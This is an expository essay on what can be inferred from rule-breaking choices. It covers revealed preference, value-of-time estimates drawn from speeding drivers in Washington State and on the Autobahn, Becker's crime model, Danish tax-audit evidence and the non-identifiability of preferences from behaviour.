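# Whether Rule-Breaking Choices Can Show What People Ought to Value

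## Choices, rules and the kinds of conclusion at stake

A driver does 80 miles an hour on a road with a limit of 70. Over a 35-mile trip, this saves her three minutes and 45 seconds, but she risks a fine and is somewhat more likely to crash, which could hurt other people as well as herself. Economists treat such choices as evidence of what people value, and some have used speeding to estimate the monetary value of drivers' time. Machine learning researchers do something similar when they infer the goals that recorded behaviour would serve.

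People disagree about how much follows from the driver's choice. An observer might conclude only that she trades minutes against danger at a certain rate. He might also conclude that the trade is good for her, that a government should count her saved minutes as a benefit when it sets speed limits, or that other drivers ought to weigh minutes and danger as she does. Evidence for the first conclusion is easily mistaken for evidence for the others. Distinguishing them requires a few ideas from economics and philosophy, the oldest of which concerns the link between choosing something and preferring it.

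### Revealed preference

Nineteenth-century economists thought people bought what gave them the most pleasure. Nobody found a good way to measure pleasure, and by the 1930s many economists used only rankings, which show that a person puts one option above another but not how far above. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to go further and start again, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). Utility was the name for whatever quantity people supposedly maximise. Samuelson would begin with people's choices, which anyone can observe, and define preference in terms of them.

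In the sense that grew out of his proposal, a revealed preference is a ranking that an observer attributes to someone because it fits what she chose from the available options. The driver could have driven at 70 but drove at 80, so the observer attributes to her a ranking of 80 above 70.

Choices support a ranking only if they are consistent, and Samuelson's condition for consistency is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Its core idea, as the historian of economics Hands roughly puts it in *The Road to Rationalization*, is that someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. Suppose a shopper spends $20 on basket A, six loaves and two cheeses, in a week when a loaf costs $2 and a cheese $4. Basket B, two loaves and three cheeses, would have cost $16, so she could have bought it instead. Her purchase reveals a preference for A over B.

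The next week she buys B. If a cheese now costs $5 and a loaf still costs $2, she pays $19 for B, while A would have cost $22. She could not have bought A on a budget of $19, so her two purchases are consistent. But suppose the price of a loaf has also fallen to $1. Then B costs $17 and A only $16. She has now bought B when A was cheaper, after buying A when B was cheaper. No fixed ranking that places more food above less can produce both purchases, and the weak axiom forbids the pair. Let p be the prices when she bought A and p′ the prices when she bought B. The axiom requires that if p·A ≥ p·B, then p′·A > p′·B, where p·A is the cost of basket A at prices p.

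The weak axiom compares baskets two at a time. Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger axiom in 1950, which also rules out longer loops (A over B, B over C, C over A). As Isaac explains in lecture notes on the theory, a shopper's purchases obey the stronger axiom exactly when some well-behaved ranking could have generated them. That ranking need not correspond to anything in the shopper's head.

Choices that look inconsistent can turn out to be consistent once the rules behind them are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who would take an apple from a bowl that also held an orange, but takes nothing when the apple is the last piece of fruit. Her choices appear to break the weak axiom, because she picks the apple over nothing in one case and nothing over the apple in the other, but she is being polite. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*,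 used a general version of this point to argue that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Similarly, a driver who does 80 where the law allows it and 70 where it does not has not contradicted herself, because doing 80 legally and doing 80 illegally are different options to her. An observer who did not know about the limit could not tell that the options differed.

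### Summary or cause

The word "preference" has two quite different meanings. It can mean a compact description of a pattern in someone's choices, or a mental attitude towards the options that helps to explain those choices.

Economists have defended the first view strongly. In 2008, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote, "Standard economics does not address mental processes." In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) points out that "revealed preference theory" can refer to at least three things: a research programme that builds rankings from choice data, a thesis that economists should use only choices as evidence, and a thesis that preferences are only patterns in choice. Researchers can use the programme's tools without accepting either thesis, as they do in much applied work.

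Beck reviews two standard objections to the last thesis. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict his next meal badly. Similarly, if a driver's faulty speedometer reads 70 when she is doing 80, her speed is not evidence that she prefers 80. Since different preferences, combined with different beliefs, can lead to the same choice, the choice and the preference cannot be the same thing.

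The second objection is that a pattern of behavior cannot cause itself. People say that the driver sped because she preferred to arrive early. If her preference is just the pattern of her driving, this explanation amounts to saying that she sped because she speeds.

Defenders of the choice-pattern view reply that economists often have good reason to treat the mind as a black box, because psychological theories of decision are contested and an economic model that depends on none of them will apply more widely. Beck accepts these advantages but argues that a rival view, functionalism, has them too. A functionalist identifies a preference by what causes it and what it leads to, and need not know what underlying mechanism plays that role. Guala takes preferences to be dispositions to choose, which depend on belief and can have many different underlying causes, and rejects both the behavioural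 and the mental readings.

Patterns in drivers' choices are enough to forecast traffic as long as the drivers' beliefs and circumstances stay the same, but they can't establish what a driver values, because that is a question about her attitudes. Rubinstein and Salant (2008) illustrate this in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* with a deliberately extreme case. A person has clear desires but, because of a fault in how he makes decisions, always picks the option that satisfies them least. His choices are perfectly consistent, so a ranking fits them, but it is the reverse of his real ranking.

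They also show that some preferences cannot be revealed by anyone's choices. Suppose two players each pick action a or action b. Both players most prefer that they both pick a, then that they both pick b, and least prefer failing to match. A player's choices can reveal that he wants to match the other, but not that he would rather they both picked a than both picked b, because neither controls what the other does. Yet that unrevealed preference is the only reason to call one outcome better than the other. Rules that depend on many people at once raise the same difficulty, since a driver, for example, chooses only her own speed.

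### What makes a choice rule-breaking

A collective rule is a law or shared norm that works because most people follow it. Speed limits, taxes and queues are examples. A queue gives everyone a turn only while nearly everyone stays in it, and someone who pushes to the front gains because the others keep their places.

A rule-breaking choice is a choice to violate a collective rule for one's own benefit while others mostly keep it. The speeding driver makes one if she knows the limit and her speed and is simply in a hurry. The definition excludes several kinds of violation that can look the same to an observer.

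The driver with the faulty speedometer made an honest mistake, because she didn't choose to break the limit. A man who drives at 80 because his passenger has stopped breathing does choose to break it, but his case is an emergency exception. Most people who support the limit would allow anyone in his place to break it, even if the driver were trying to save his own life.

Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, defined civil disobedience as a "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", one that usually aims to change the law or the government's policies. Henry David Thoreau, who gave his reasons in the essay now known as "Civil Disobedience", refused for years to pay his poll tax in protest against slavery and the war with Mexico, and he went to jail for it in 1846. A tax dodger withholds the same money but hopes that nobody notices. According to the Stanford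 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, most theorists use this difference in motive and openness to distinguish civil disobedience from ordinary crime, though they disagree about how open the act has to be. Some cases are hard to classify. People who illegally obstruct a new highway through their own neighbourhood may be protesting sincerely and also protecting their own interests, and Robin Hood was a criminal without being selfish. But the central cases are clear enough to affect what we can infer from a choice to break the law, since a protest like Thoreau's is poor evidence of how much he liked money.

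A speed camera would record the same speed for a driver in a hurry, one speeding by mistake, one with a dying passenger and one protesting against the limit. To know that any of them made a rule-breaking choice, an observer must already know something about what that driver believed and wanted, which is also what the observer hoped to learn from the choice.

### The inverse problem

To predict how fast a driver will go, we start with what she values, what she believes about cameras and crashes, and what her car can do. The inverse problem is to infer values and beliefs from the observed choices they produced.

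Economists face a version of this problem when they infer preferences from purchases. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, call it recoverability and report that many different preferences will usually fit the same purchases. Without further assumptions, an economist can at best find the whole set of preferences that fit. That set can be very wide if there is only one purchase to go on. Each further purchase, at different prices, may rule out some candidates, and if the data became completely dense in prices and quantities, the bounds would narrow to a single answer.

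That is an encouraging result, but it concerns shoppers who face posted prices and know what is in the basket. Models of consumer choice typically assume, as Beck notes, that buyers have all the relevant information about their options. The driver has no posted price. Going at 80 brings a chance of a fine, a chance of a crash and perhaps some discomfort at breaking a rule, and her choice depends on how large she thinks those are. One driver at 80 may be desperate to arrive and fairly sure that the cameras work. Another may care little about arriving early and believe that the cameras are switched off. Watching them drive at 80 on the same road more times would not reveal this difference in their values. The observer needs to see what they do when something changes, or to find out what they believe.

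### Four claims

If the observer overcomes these difficulties and learns what motivated the driver, he can make four kinds of claims about her choice. Each goes further beyond the observed behaviour than the one before it and needs an additional premise.

The descriptive claim is about how the person makes trade-offs, such as how much added danger and risk of a fine the driver will accept to arrive three minutes and 45 seconds sooner. If the observer can put a dollar value on what she gives up, he can state the trade-off in dollars per hour saved. He must solve the inverse problem even to make this claim, but making it doesn't commit him to approving of her trade-off.

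The next claim is prudential, meaning that it is about what is good for the person. In this case, the claim is that the driver is better off doing 80 than she would have been doing 70. Getting from the description to this claim requires a bridge premise, which is a value claim that, added to facts about choices, yields a conclusion about what ought to be done. Here the premise would be that people are better off when they get what they prefer, perhaps with conditions about how well informed they are. Mainstream economics has often relied on a similar premise. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe neoclassical economics as judging outcomes by whether they satisfy preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers hold that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off, though a number defend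 more refined versions of the view.

The social claim is about what counts in judging policy. Suppose a government is deciding whether to install more cameras, which would slow the driver down. On the social claim, her lost minutes should count against installing them. This requires both that the minutes are good for her and that her gain has standing, meaning that the assessment should count it even though she gets it by breaking the law. Even then, someone must decide how to weigh her minutes against the danger to everyone else on the road.

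The moral claim, at the top, is that drivers in general ought to treat a few saved minutes as worth the danger she imposed to save them. Moving from what people do weigh to what they ought to weigh crosses the gap between "is" and "ought", so it needs a premise that already contains an "ought". One such premise is "Drivers ought to balance time against other people's safety in the way that most drivers do". A person could accept everything the observer has learned about the driver, agree that her saved minutes were good for her and should count in the decision about cameras, and still reject that premise.

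## Estimating the value of time from speeding drivers

An economist can estimate how much the driver values her time by assuming that she picks the speed with the lowest total cost, including the value of her time. A faster trip saves time but burns more fuel and makes a fine or a crash more likely. If we know how steeply these costs rise with speed, we can calculate what an hour must be worth to her for her chosen speed to be the cheapest.

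### From a speed to the price of an hour

Suppose the driver values an hour at v dollars and drives at s miles an hour. Each mile takes her 1/s hours, so the time costs her v/s. Let F(s) be what she spends on fuel per mile, and L(s) what she can expect to lose per mile through fines and accidents. The part of L that comes from fines is the expected sanction, meaning the probability that the police catch her multiplied by the penalty. Her total cost per mile is

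C(s) = v/s + F(s) + L(s)

At the cheapest speed, going slightly faster would save exactly as much in time as it added in fuel, fines and accidents. As speed rises, the time cost falls at the rate v/s², while the other costs rise at the rates F′(s) and L′(s). Setting the saving equal to the added cost and rearranging gives

v = s² × [F′(s) + L′(s)]

Suppose, for example, that the driver chooses 70 mph, and that at that speed one more mph would add $0.0015 to the fuel cost of each mile. Then v is 4,900 × $0.0015, or $7.35 an hour. One more mph would save her about 0.73 seconds a mile, and she is willing to pay at most 0.15 cents for that saving, which works out to $7.35 an hour.

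If driving one mph faster also adds 0.1 cents a mile in expected fines and accident losses, she pays a total of 0.25 cents to save the same fraction of a second, so her time is worth $12.25 an hour to her. An estimate that left out fines and accidents would be 40 percent too low. Leaving out a cost of speed always makes the estimate too low, while leaving out a benefit makes it too high, because a driver who enjoys going fast is paying partly for the enjoyment.

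The formula also assumes that costs rise smoothly, but a speed limit can make them jump. Suppose the extra $0.001 is all fines and applies only above 70. For a driver doing exactly 70, each extra mph would cost $0.0015 a mile without fines and $0.0025 with them. She would stay at the limit if she valued her time at anything between $7.35 and $12.25 an hour, so an economist can infer only that range from her speed. An economist who knows the expected sanction can infer a single value from a driver's choice of 74, so in this one respect the rule-breaker's choice is more informative.

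### Highway drivers in Washington State

In *Value of time*, Wolff (2014) applied this reasoning to real traffic. He used hourly speed records from 2005 to 2008 for both directions of traffic at four sites on rural highways in Washington State. The limit was 70 mph, the highest in the state. The roads were straight and level, and each lane carried only about one vehicle every 30 seconds, so most drivers could choose their own speed.

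The average speed was 69.19 mph overall and 70.82 mph from 4 to 6 p.m. on weekdays, the hours Wolff used for his main analysis. He does not give the share of drivers who exceeded the 70 mph limit, but an afternoon average above it suggests that a large share did. Speeding is common on American roads. AutoGuide's *Speeding Barely Saves Time But Costs Americans Billions* reports that University of Minnesota researchers found at least one instance of speeding in more than 43 percent of 120 million trips.

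Over those four years the price of gasoline ranged from $1.83 to $4.41 a gallon, and Wolff tested whether drivers slowed down when it rose. In weekly data for the small hours, speeds rose by 0.46 mph for every extra dollar. But gasoline tends to cost more in summer, when the days are long and the roads are dry, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once Wolff allowed for the month.

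Wolff then switched to hourly data and dropped the hours with rain, freezing temperatures, poor visibility or unusually slow traffic. After adjusting for site, month, year, hour, income and unemployment, he found that drivers slowed by 0.27 mph for each extra dollar in the price of a gallon of gas. This estimate depends on which hours are excluded. When he put back all but the rainy hours, the fall in speed shrank to 0.18 mph, and when he included those too, it shrank to 0.13 mph. Neither of these smaller estimates is clearly different from zero.

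To estimate the value of time, Wolff imagines a driver covering 70.82 miles as gasoline rises from $3 to $4 a gallon. She slows from 70.82 to 70.55 mph, which adds 14 seconds to an hour's drive and saves her 4.6 cents in fuel. He assumes an average of 1.2 people in the car, so the delay takes up about 17 seconds of people's time. Using unrounded figures, the saving works out to $10.02 per hour of that time.

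The 0.27 mph slowdown barely affects the $10.02 figure. If drivers had slowed by half as much, they would have saved half as much fuel and lost half as much time, so the ratio would have been almost the same. The $10.02 comes from putting the average speed, the $4 price and the fuel consumption of typical cars into v = s² × F′(s), then dividing the result among 1.2 people. The response to fuel prices matters because it is evidence that drivers take fuel into account when they choose a speed. Without that, there would be no reason to read their speed as a balance between fuel and time.

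### Tickets and accidents

The $10.02 leaves out L(s), and Wolff estimated how much difference this makes. The fine was $93 for driving up to 5 mph over the limit and $113 for driving 6 to 10 mph over. Wolff divided the State Patrol's count of speeding tickets by the miles that people drove, and matched the fines to the speeds in his data. He assumed that police ignored anyone driving slower than 75 mph. On these assumptions, the average driver's expected sanction was 11.5 cents per hour of driving. Slowing by 0.27 mph would cut that by about half a cent and delay the driver by only 14 seconds, so including the sanction adds $1.17 an hour to the value of time.

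A similar calculation for accidents adds another $1.50, bringing the total to about $12.70. Leaving out both amounts would have caused an error of 27 percent of the first estimate, even for a change in speed that no passenger would notice.

These corrections depend heavily on assumptions. In his online appendix, Wolff shows that the correction for tickets would be $0.62 if police ticketed drivers at any speed above 70, and $2.10 if they ticketed only those above 80. The correction for accidents ranges from $1.00 to $3.33, depending on how sharply deaths rise with speed and the dollar value placed on preventing a death. The lowest of the three dollar values he tried, about $2.1 million, comes from a study of states that raised their speed limits, and that estimate was itself calculated using a value of time.

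Wolff treats $12.70 as an upper bound because, he argues, his assumptions overstate the benefits of slowing down. For instance, he assumes that when one driver slows, the traffic around her does too. But using the largest figure for each correction would give about $15.45, so $12.70 is an upper bound only if his middle scenarios are generous enough. He also relies on actual ticket rates and official values for preventing deaths, which may not match what drivers believe or care about.

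Wolff reports the result as 45 to 63 percent of the average hourly wage before tax. The lower end uses the statewide wage of $22.32, and the upper end uses the $20.07 wage of the rural areas near his sites, which widens the range. In the 2012 working version, he compared both dollar figures with the statewide wage and got 45 to 57 percent.

Both ranges fall between the results of other methods. Wolff cites a study of Los Angeles drivers who paid to use a faster lane, which estimated the value of time at 93 percent of the wage, and a survey-based study with estimates of 14 to 27 percent. He suspects that the toll-lane figure is too high because those drivers were also paying to escape the frustration of a traffic jam. The main appeal of his method is that fewer other considerations affect how fast people drive on an empty road.

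### A response smaller than the model predicts

Wolff also considers the small response an advantage, since a driver who slows by a quarter of a mile an hour changes little else about her trip. But the response is far smaller than his own cost model implies. If time and fuel were the only costs, a one-third rise in the price of gasoline would raise the marginal fuel cost F′ by a third, so s² would have to fall by a quarter for v to stay the same. A driver who chose 70.82 mph at $3 a gallon would choose about 61 mph at $4. If we add Wolff's estimates for tickets and accidents, and assume that those costs rise steadily with speed, the predicted fall is still about 7 mph, whereas the drivers in his data slowed by 0.27 mph.

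Economists express such responses as elasticities, here the percentage change in speed for each 1 percent rise in the price of fuel. The version with only time and fuel implies an elasticity of about −0.5, but Wolff's estimate is −0.01.

One possible explanation is that something else, most obviously the speed limit, discourages drivers much more strongly just above 70 mph. If the limit is keeping drivers near 70, fuel is only a small part of what stops them from going faster, and a value of time calculated mainly from fuel costs will be too low.

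Alternatively, drivers may not be weighing fuel against time precisely. Wolff doubts that many of them calculate the tradeoff, and suggests that high fuel prices simply prompt them to ease off the pedal or turn down the cruise control. Drivers can also misjudge how much time they save by speeding, and in the questionnaires behind *Driving Faster or Slower*, professional truck drivers underestimated how much fuel they would save by slowing down. If this explanation is right, the formula converts a habit into a dollar figure that may have little to do with what the driver wants.

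### The same calculation without a speed limit

The best place to separate these explanations would be a fast road with no speed limit, such as large parts of the German Autobahn. *No Need for Speed* (Hagedorn, Kösters and colleagues, 2023) uses minute-by-minute records covering more than two billion passing cars, collected at 50 measuring stations in North Rhine-Westphalia between 2017 and 2022. Forty-three of the stations were on sections without a limit, and the other seven were on sections with one.

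A 10 percent rise in fuel prices lowered speeds by 0.47 percent on sections with no speed limit and by 0.33 percent on sections with one. For the sections with no limit, Hagedorn and colleagues estimate a value of time of €20.71 an hour, or 83 percent of the average wage before tax.

| Road | Average speed | Elasticity of speed to fuel price | Value of time | Share of gross wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
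| Washington, 70 mph limit (Wolff) | 70.8 mph (afternoons) | −0.01 | $10.02 to $12.70 | 45 to 63% |
| Autobahn, with limit (Hagedorn and colleagues) | 112.0 km/h (70 mph) | −0.033 | none given | none given |
| Autobahn, no limit (Hagedorn and colleagues) | 124.9 km/h (78 mph) | −0.047 | €20.71 | 83% |

Hagedorn and colleagues explain the difference in elasticities with a hypothetical driver who would like to drive at 105 km/h but keeps to the limit of 100 to avoid a ticket. When fuel becomes more expensive, her ideal speed drops by 8 km/h to 97, but an observer sees her slow by only 3 km/h, from 100 to 97. The other 5 km/h goes unobserved because the limit was already keeping her that far below her ideal speed. If the price rise had lowered her ideal speed by only 4 km/h, to 101, the observer would have seen no response.

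The limit also distorts her apparent value of time, but in a different way. The size of the response mostly cancels out of the calculation, so the error comes mainly from her driving at 100 when she would choose 105 if she weighed only time, fuel and danger. The formula squares the speed, so an economist who ignored the limit would get a value of time at least 9 percent too low. He couldn't fix this by adding the fines she pays, because she pays none. He would need to know what fine she thinks she is avoiding, and even then her speed would give him only a range of possible values.

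The Autobahn evidence for this distortion is good, but other differences between the sections confound it. The sections with speed limits carried more traffic, about 22 cars a minute compared with 17. Hagedorn and colleagues also point out that slowing down saves more fuel at higher speeds, so drivers on the unlimited sections had more to gain from slowing down. Some of the gap between −0.033 and −0.047 might therefore exist even if limits distorted nothing. We also can't attribute the whole difference between Wolff's 45 to 63 percent and the German 83 percent to the absence of a limit, because the countries, years, cars and fuel prices all differ.

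Hagedorn and colleagues also suggest that the American drivers largely obeyed their speed limits, on the grounds that the highest speeds in studies like Wolff's were no more than 10 percent over the limit. But the maximum in Wolff's data, 76.88 mph, is the highest hourly average at any site, not the speed of the fastest car. His detectors had a separate category for vehicles going faster than 100 mph.

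Even without a speed limit, the elasticity of −0.047 is only about a tenth of −0.5. Part of the gap arises because fuel use rises ever more steeply at Autobahn speeds, so drivers need to slow down only a little to rebalance fuel costs against time. Attention also seems to matter. On the unlimited sections, the elasticity was only −0.012 when fuel cost less than €2 a litre and −0.110 when it cost more. A fixed value of time doesn't explain a ninefold jump at a round number. Hagedorn and colleagues note that prices above €2 got heavy news coverage, which may have made drivers think about fuel.

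Other reports on the same price shock are mixed. Puls and Wendt, in *How is traffic reacting to high fuel prices*, found that off-peak motorway traffic in Germany initially slowed by about 3 km/h, but the effect did not last. Clean Energy Wire's *High fuel prices not slowing down German motorists, road use data suggests* reports that an analyst at the traffic-data company Inrix saw no link between fuel prices and driving behaviour.

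The fastest drivers respond least to fuel prices. Among cars travelling alone on unlimited sections, Hagedorn and colleagues found no significant response from those doing 130 km/h or more. Watkins and Wolff (2014) used the Washington data in *Analysis of Heterogenous Speeding Behavior* and found the largest reductions among cars doing 70 to 80 mph and much weaker ones above 85. The number of cars above 100 mph seemed to rise with the price of gasoline, although that estimate is very uncertain.

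The drivers who exceed the limit by the most may put a very high value on their time. But they may also like driving fast or have an employer who pays for the fuel, and in either case the formula would overstate what an hour is worth to them. So the method is least reliable for these drivers. It works better for the average driver, who in Wolff's data was less than 1 mph over the limit.

### How planners use the figure

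Governments use the value of time to decide which roads to build. Suppose a new bypass would save 10,000 people five minutes each per day, or about 833 hours in total. That time is worth $10,000 a day at $12 an hour, but only $5,000 at $6. A planner compares this benefit with the cost of construction. According to Wolff, the US Department of Transportation had to make this comparison for every large infrastructure project, and its baseline valued time at 50 percent of the gross wage. In 2010 the department estimated that raising the baseline to 75 percent would add $8.6 billion a year to highway spending and shift money from resurfacing old roads to widening them. Hagedorn and colleagues offer their own figure for similar assessments of Autobahn projects.

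Speed data can support only the first of three claims that a planner relies on when she uses the figure this way. The first is the descriptive claim that travellers trade money for time at about this rate. The second is the prudential claim that saving the time makes them better off, by roughly what they would have paid for it. The third is the social claim that these gains should count in a public decision, where she can add them up across people and compare the total with the cost.

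She doesn't need the moral claim. She also doesn't have to decide whether illegal gains have standing, because the minutes a bypass saves are legal gains, even if she estimated their value from drivers who were speeding.

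## Why one rule-breaking choice fits many different values

Wolff's estimate of what drivers' time is worth leaves out any reluctance to break the speed limit, so it is too low for a driver who feels some. The speed records can't show whether she does, because a driver who hates breaking the law but is badly late may drive at 74, and so may a driver who is slightly late and doesn't care about the law.

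### The decision to break a rule

Economists usually describe this decision with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the original article, assumes that someone commits an offence if it gives him more expected utility than he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. Suppose he gains Y from the offence, faces a probability p of conviction, and would find the punishment as bad as losing f dollars. His expected utility is

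EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts income into utility. Becker lets Y include "psychic" as well as monetary income, so any thrill or guilt is already inside it.

It is easier to see what an observer can infer if the guilt has its own symbol. The moral cost, m, is the disutility that a person attaches to breaking a rule as such, apart from any penalty. If g is what the gain is worth to him and he doesn't mind risk, he breaks the rule when

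g − pf − m > 0

Suppose driving in a bus lane would get someone to an appointment on time, which is worth $40 to her. The fine is $300 and her chance of being fined is 0.1, so the expected fine is $30. If she has no moral objection to using the lane, she comes out $10 ahead on average by using it.

Now suppose she stays out of it. Her moral cost may be above $10, or she may think the chance of a fine is more than 0.133 (40 divided by 300). Being on time may be worth less than $30 to her, or she may dislike risk. Here are four people who keep the rule for these different reasons, and a fifth who breaks it.

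| Person | Value of the gain | Believed chance of a fine | Expected fine | Moral cost | Allowance for risk | Net gain from breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $40 | 0.10 | $30 | $15 | $0 | −$5 |
| Ben | $40 | 0.15 | $45 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| Carla | $40 | 0.10 | $30 | $0 | $12 | −$2 |
| Dev | $25 | 0.10 | $30 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| Eve | $40 | 0.04 | $12 | $25 | $0 | $3 |

Only Ana obeys the rule out of conscience. Of the five, Eve minds breaking it the most, but she uses the bus lane because she thinks the police hardly ever check it. An observer who concluded from her choice that she cares less about rules than Ben does would be wrong, because she cares more.

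Carla's $12 depends on how much money she has. Suppose she has $500 and any given percentage change in her money matters equally to her, however much she has. If she uses the lane, she has a 90 percent chance of ending up with the equivalent of $540 and a 10 percent chance of $240. To her, that gamble is only as good as a certain $498, so she keeps her $500 and stays out of the lane. If she had $1,000 but the same values and attitude to risk, the gamble would be worth about $1,005 to her, and she would use the lane.

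Watching what Carla or Eve does when the fine changes would help, but it wouldn't show her gain and her moral cost separately. Suppose another driver uses the lane whenever the fine is below $250 and stays out when it is higher. At $250 she is indifferent, so if she doesn't mind risk, g − m must equal 250p. That is $25 if she believes the chance of being fined is 0.1, and $50 if she believes it is 0.2. A difference of $25 could mean a gain of $25 and no moral cost, a gain of $40 and a moral cost of $15, or a gain of $400 and a moral cost of $375. Varying the fine can never show which, because g and m affect her choice only through the difference between them.

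A legal way to get the same benefit would let an observer separate the driver's gain from her moral cost. If there were also a toll lane that saved her the same time, and she would pay up to $40 to use it, then her gain would be $40 and her moral cost $15. The observer would still need to know how likely she thinks a fine is. The benefit would also have to be the same in both lanes, and it wouldn't be if she enjoyed getting away with something.

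In his own article, Becker infers offenders' attitude to risk from their choices, and this inference is open to challenge. Judges had long said that the chance of conviction deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and early studies of seven felonies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, generally supported this. With a 0.1 chance of a $300 fine, the expected sanction is $30, and doubling either the chance or the fine raises it to $60. People who are indifferent to risk should respond equally to both changes. The larger fine is the bigger gamble, so it should deter people who like risk less than the higher chance does. Becker therefore concludes that offenders, on balance, prefer risk.

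But offenders might hear about their friends' arrests sooner than about changes in sentencing. They would then respond more to the chance of conviction even if they disliked risk, so Becker's conclusion about their attitude to risk depends on an assumption about what they know.

He didn't claim that the model revealed anyone's conscience. He put the remaining influences on a person's offences, including "his willingness to commit an illegal act", into a single catch-all variable, and noted that education might make people more law-abiding. He also wrote that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. That may be true of Eve and Ben, but nobody could establish it from their driving. (Becker goes on to count offenders' gains as gains to society, a disputed step that his account of the decision doesn't need.)

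A deeper doubt is whether m belongs in the equation at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that without a law, people may well decide as economists suppose, by weighing every reason for and against an act. On the view Hoeft et al. (2025) take from Raz, a law simplifies the decision instead of adding one more cost to it. A driver who thinks like this sees the bus-lane sign and stops deliberating. She has no moral cost of $15 or $500 because she isn't trading the rule against anything, and an economist who calculated one would be describing a comparison she never made.

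### Honest taxpayers or informed tax collectors

Tax evasion is a good test case because economists had a precise model of it that seemed to fail, and the most popular explanation for the failure was that people have a conscience.

The model comes from Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*. A taxpayer earns W and chooses how much of it, X, to declare. She pays tax at rate t on what she declares. With probability p the authorities audit her and find the rest, and she then pays a penalty at a higher rate, s, on everything that she hid. Her expected utility is

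EU = (1 − p) × U(W − tX) + p × U(W − tX − s(W − X))

Hiding one dollar saves her t for certain and costs her ps on average, so she should hide something whenever ps is less than t. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent, the penalty rate is 60 percent and the chance of an audit is 2 percent. For each dollar she hides, she has a 98 percent chance of gaining 30 cents and a 2 percent chance of losing 30 cents.

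Dislike of risk can explain why a taxpayer would hide less income, but not why she would hide none. Carla had to accept or reject a gamble of a fixed size, large relative to her savings. A taxpayer can make the gamble as small as she likes, and on the usual assumptions about risk aversion, even a very cautious person should accept a small enough gamble at such good odds.

If the chance of detection is as low as the audit rate, the model predicts that nearly everyone will cheat a little. But overall evasion is low in rich countries. Many researchers concluded that the model left out "tax morale", a willingness to pay because one believes one ought to. On this view, most taxpayers are like Ana in the bus-lane table.

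An employee who reports all her wages may have no scruples about evading tax. She may know that her employer has already told the tax authority what she earns. If she left out $1,000, the authority could notice the mismatch without an audit. The chance of detection would be close to 1, and she would lose about 30 cents for each dollar she hid.

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues tested this with a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reports, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. Since third parties report most Danish income, the overall rate of evasion was modest.

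Comparing wages with other income doesn't settle the matter by itself, since people with plenty of income that no third party reports, such as the self-employed, might have different consciences from people on a salary. But the following year, the tax authority sent randomly selected taxpayers a letter threatening an audit. Because the selection was random, the people who got letters were, on average, as honest as those who didn't. They reported more of the income that only they could report, but the letters made no difference to income that third parties had already reported. This fits the idea that people cheat where they expect to get away with it. The letters might also have stirred some people's consciences, but it is hard to see why conscience would affect one kind of income and not the other, unless people were already declaring the other kind in full.

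NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* summarizes a study of 42,784 taxpayers in which Kleven and colleagues attribute low evasion in advanced economies more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance. Their explanation is a strong reason not to treat high compliance as proof of tax morale, but it is weaker evidence that taxpayers lack morale. An employee whose wages the tax authority already knows has no real opportunity to cheat on them, so her honesty about that income doesn't show whether she would cheat if she could. She might have no moral reluctance or a great deal. Auditors can also count only the evasion they find, so some self-employed people who appear honest may have hidden their income well.

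### Perfect maximisers and perfect minimisers

The bus-lane table is based on the assumption that people try to get what they want and mostly succeed. Without that assumption, it is much harder for an observer to infer people's values from their choices, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

They imagine an observer who already knows a person's policy, π, which is exactly what she would do in every situation. The observer wants to split this policy into two parts. One is a reward function, R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. The other is a planner, p, which stands for everything that turns her values into actions, including her reasoning, biases and mistakes. (This p is not the chance of a fine.) A pair fits if applying the planner to the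 reward function produces the policy, so that p(R) = π.

Consider a driver who slows down wherever she sees a speed camera and speeds everywhere else. Let R give 1 point for slowing down at a camera, 1 point for speeding where there is none, and 0 for anything else. Each of the following accounts predicts her behaviour perfectly:

- She values what R rewards and always picks the action with the highest score.
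- Her values are −R, the exact opposite. She loses a point for slowing down at a camera and for speeding elsewhere, and she always picks the action with the lowest score.
- She values nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

Rubinstein and Salant describe one man who always picks what he wants least. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a similar reversed account can be given of any person, whatever theory of her values we start with. If a planner p and a reward function R fit someone's behaviour, then so do the reward function −R and the planner −p, which treats every reward function as if its sign were reversed, because the two reversals cancel out. They also prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward function.

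More observation doesn't help, because the observer in their proof can already predict everything the driver will do. He still can't tell whether she would be grateful or angry if he switched off the cameras.

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. The program for any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the driver's policy, since applying the planner to the reward function produces that policy. The perfect maximiser, the perfect minimiser and the driver who values nothing need hardly any information beyond this, so they are among the simplest theories.

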